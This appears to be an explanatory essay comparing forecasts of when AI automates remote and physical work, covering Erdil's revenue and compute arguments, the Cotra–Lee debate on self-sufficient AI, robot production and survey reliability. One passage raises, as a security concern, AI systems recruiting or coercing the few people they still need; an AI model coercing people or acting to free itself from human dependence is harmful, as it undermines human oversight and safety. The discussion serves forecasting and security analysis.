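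Two of the five, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, now work with Brendan Halstead on forecasts of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to Jason Lee, Kokotajlo's forecast in April 2026 was 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

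They previously relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up software engineers' work. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the threshold were five times, the remainder would have to grow from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings. The method is easier to connect to real work than a time horizon, but it still measures only programming.

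### Why remote work itself might take decades

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects full automation of remote work in about 20 years, or around 2045, with roughly a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. He bases this partly on how much money AI would earn if it did all remote work:

1. US workers receive about 60% of national income, and jobs that people can do from home pay about 46% of wages. Together these figures imply about $7.4 trillion a year.
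2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer remote jobs.
3. If the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

Erdil expects growth to slow before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling took one year, seven doublings would take about 26 years instead of seven.

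Nvidia's revenue has not followed that path so far. It reached $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 106% on a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. If it doubled every year, it would pass $20 trillion a year in just under six years. This is a good reason to raise the 30% estimate, though companies may be buying chips well before they earn any income from them.

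A second argument is that AI will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. By that estimate, all the Nvidia data-centre chips in use at the end of 2024 matched only about four million brains. If current price trends continue, spending $10 trillion a year in 20 years' time would buy around ten times the computing power of all human brains. This estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and he says it is unclear whether AI software will be more or less efficient than the brain.

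Many forecasters who predict earlier dates expect AI to speed up AI research before it can do most other jobs. Erdil thinks this research needs chips and data for experiments, as well as ideas. He gives only about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms will become ten times faster within ten years, even for a few months, while the supply of chips no more than doubles.

Even if AI automates remote work late, physical labour could follow soon after. If AI could not do every remote job until 2045, manufacturers would have almost 20 more years to improve robot hands and build parts factories. Erdil also expects growth to accelerate most only after AI has automated much of the economy. Somebody could accept all his arguments and still expect physical labour to follow remote work within a few years.

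### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about automating physical work. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, such systems would have to be able to keep the power stations running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz and turn it into new chips.

Self-sufficient AI is a stricter condition than human economic irrelevance in one way, because an economy that paid people almost nothing might still need a few thousand of them. It is easier to meet in another way, because an economy of machines would not need nurses or waiters. It could therefore arrive before robots did nearly all physical labour.

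Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree almost entirely about the lag between cognitive and physical automation, in large part because they dispute whether robots mainly lack intelligence or better bodies. If Cotra is right that they mainly lack intelligence, an AI that could control today's humanoids well would already have thousands of usable bodies, and the remaining question would be how quickly factories could build more. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he thinks good enough robots are much further away.

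Lee expects that once there is a working prototype with human abilities, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. His 50-year median therefore implies a wait of 30 to 40 years for the prototype, which is longer than he expects production to take. If his production estimate is right, Cotra's ten-year forecast would require a suitable prototype almost immediately.

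Lee's range for production looks slow compared with the estimates of production after a demand shock at the end of 2027. If humanoid output reached 7.5 million a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, factories would have built 100 million about six years after the shock. If output grew by 30% a year after 2030 instead, it would take nearly nine years. But these estimates assume that manufacturers already build 200,000 humanoids a year when the shock comes, whereas Lee starts with a prototype.

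Cotra asked whether it would be right to extend the production trend, as people do for solar panels, if everybody agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but he made an exception for repairs because nobody can tell from a production trend how long a joint will last.

### How many people the machines would still need

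Lee's forecast is much less extreme for a weaker condition, in which AI makes all the decisions and directs people to do the physical work it can't do. He thinks this would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Cotra imagines millions of robots with perhaps only thousands of people helping them. Lee thinks far more people would be needed, possibly tens of millions, because the remaining work would be scattered. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there to do the rest. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

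Wages depend heavily on how many human workers are still needed. If two billion people do physical work and automated production still required 20 million of them, human labour would be essential even though 99% of those workers were unnecessary. Electricians at remote sites might have great bargaining power, but most people looking for manual jobs would not.

Cotra is more interested in how the number of people AI systems need would affect security. If they needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, they might be able to recruit or coerce enough people. She therefore wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, count the people it needs and track how that number changes.

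### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even good robots might lack the knowledge to do some jobs. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that later systems may be able to read the manuals, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, adds that a shortage of trained people already makes it hard to build chip plants in the United States. Lee isn't convinced that automation would be so profitable. He expects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks, and doubts that replacing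 the remaining staff would make a plant run much faster.

Lee's example is more relevant to sudden human extinction than to a gradual change in the economy. In a gradual change, an AI could watch human specialists and ask them questions for years while they still worked. Lee's argument is stronger for rare faults, because a specialist may not think to mention a problem that last occurred ten years ago.

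Lee and Cotra also discuss alternatives to humanoid robots. Lee compares robots with aeroplanes, which outperform birds in some respects but cannot land on a branch. A machine with all the abilities of a human body might likewise require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra thinks very intelligent AI could find such a technology sooner, perhaps by directing laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Some of the probability in her forecast comes from this possibility rather than from robot factories.

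### Signs that would change their minds

Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers build. She also expects general-purpose robots to get noticeably better at handling small changes in their surroundings in the next few years. If that progress stopped, she would predict a later date for the robot route.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids and their abilities, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands, because employers could adapt machines for the robots to use, for example by fitting larger knobs.

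Cotra and Lee would interpret growth in specialised robots differently. Cotra would count any machine that took over part of the supply chain as progress towards automation. Lee thinks specialised machines usually do 95–99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. If robotics advanced quickly but manufacturers still built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would remain essential.

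The rapid growth in humanoid shipments is some evidence for Cotra's view, though very few of those robots went into production work. There is still no data on repair costs over thousands of working hours, which is the evidence Lee cares about most.

### The forecasts compared

The AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute rows use survey medians, and the *AI 2027* row uses the scenario's original dates.

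| Forecast | Made in | Cognitive or remote work | Physical or all work | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2024 | No separate date | 2042 for every task, 2098 for every occupation | Cannot be calculated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | 2050, for non-physical work, if AGI arrives before 2100 | No date | Cannot be calculated |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 2027, superhuman AI | 2030, AI that does not need people | 2–3 years |
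| Erdil | 2025 | About 2045, all remote work | No date | Cannot be calculated |
| Cotra | 2026 | No separate date | By about 2036, self-sufficient AI | Probably under 10 years |
| Lee | 2026 | Possibly by 2036, the cognitive abilities for self-sufficient AI | About 2076, self-sufficient AI | About 40 years or more |

The last two lags are rough, because neither Cotra nor Lee gave a median date for remote work.

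### Who answers, and how earlier forecasts turned out

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks people at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that supplied the names. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers with little concern about AI risk may not have opened the 2023 invitation, to which about 15% responded. The team found that most groups it could compare had replied at similar rates, but that doesn't show how the people who didn't reply would have answered.

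Even with a higher response rate, the survey would rely on people who have published machine-learning papers. They are not necessarily experts on gearboxes, factory construction or the repair of worn joints, which could determine how long the lag lasts. Cotra and Lee are also a selected pair, since they met to continue an argument they had started on Twitter. Their forecasts are useful for understanding the disagreement, but there is no particular reason to think the midpoint between them is right.

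Recent forecasts of AI software have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and allowing six to 18 months for whatever they expected in six would have worked well. This is a reason to suspect that the 2050 date for non-physical work is too late, but it is much weaker evidence about robots.

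Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Chatbots could write passable essays by late 2022. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, but most trucks still have drivers.

Robot demonstrations, such as those of Holson's household tasks, have also sometimes come earlier than expected. Wide use has taken much longer, as with Waymo's cars and Starship's delivery robots. The lag between white-collar and physical automation ends only when robots are widely used, so the record of wide use is more relevant than that of demonstrations. But Lee chose examples that had disappointed him, and Amazon's warehouse robots show that a simple machine can spread widely when it suits the job.

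Even with clear definitions, a survey would need a direct question about the lag between the two kinds of automation. Suppose there are three equally likely futures. In the first, AI masters remote work in 2030 and robots take over physical labour in 2055. In the second, those dates are 2040 and 2042, and in the third they are 2060 and 2062. The median dates are 2040 for remote work and 2055 for physical labour, 15 years apart, but the lag is only two years in two of the futures and 25 years in the other.
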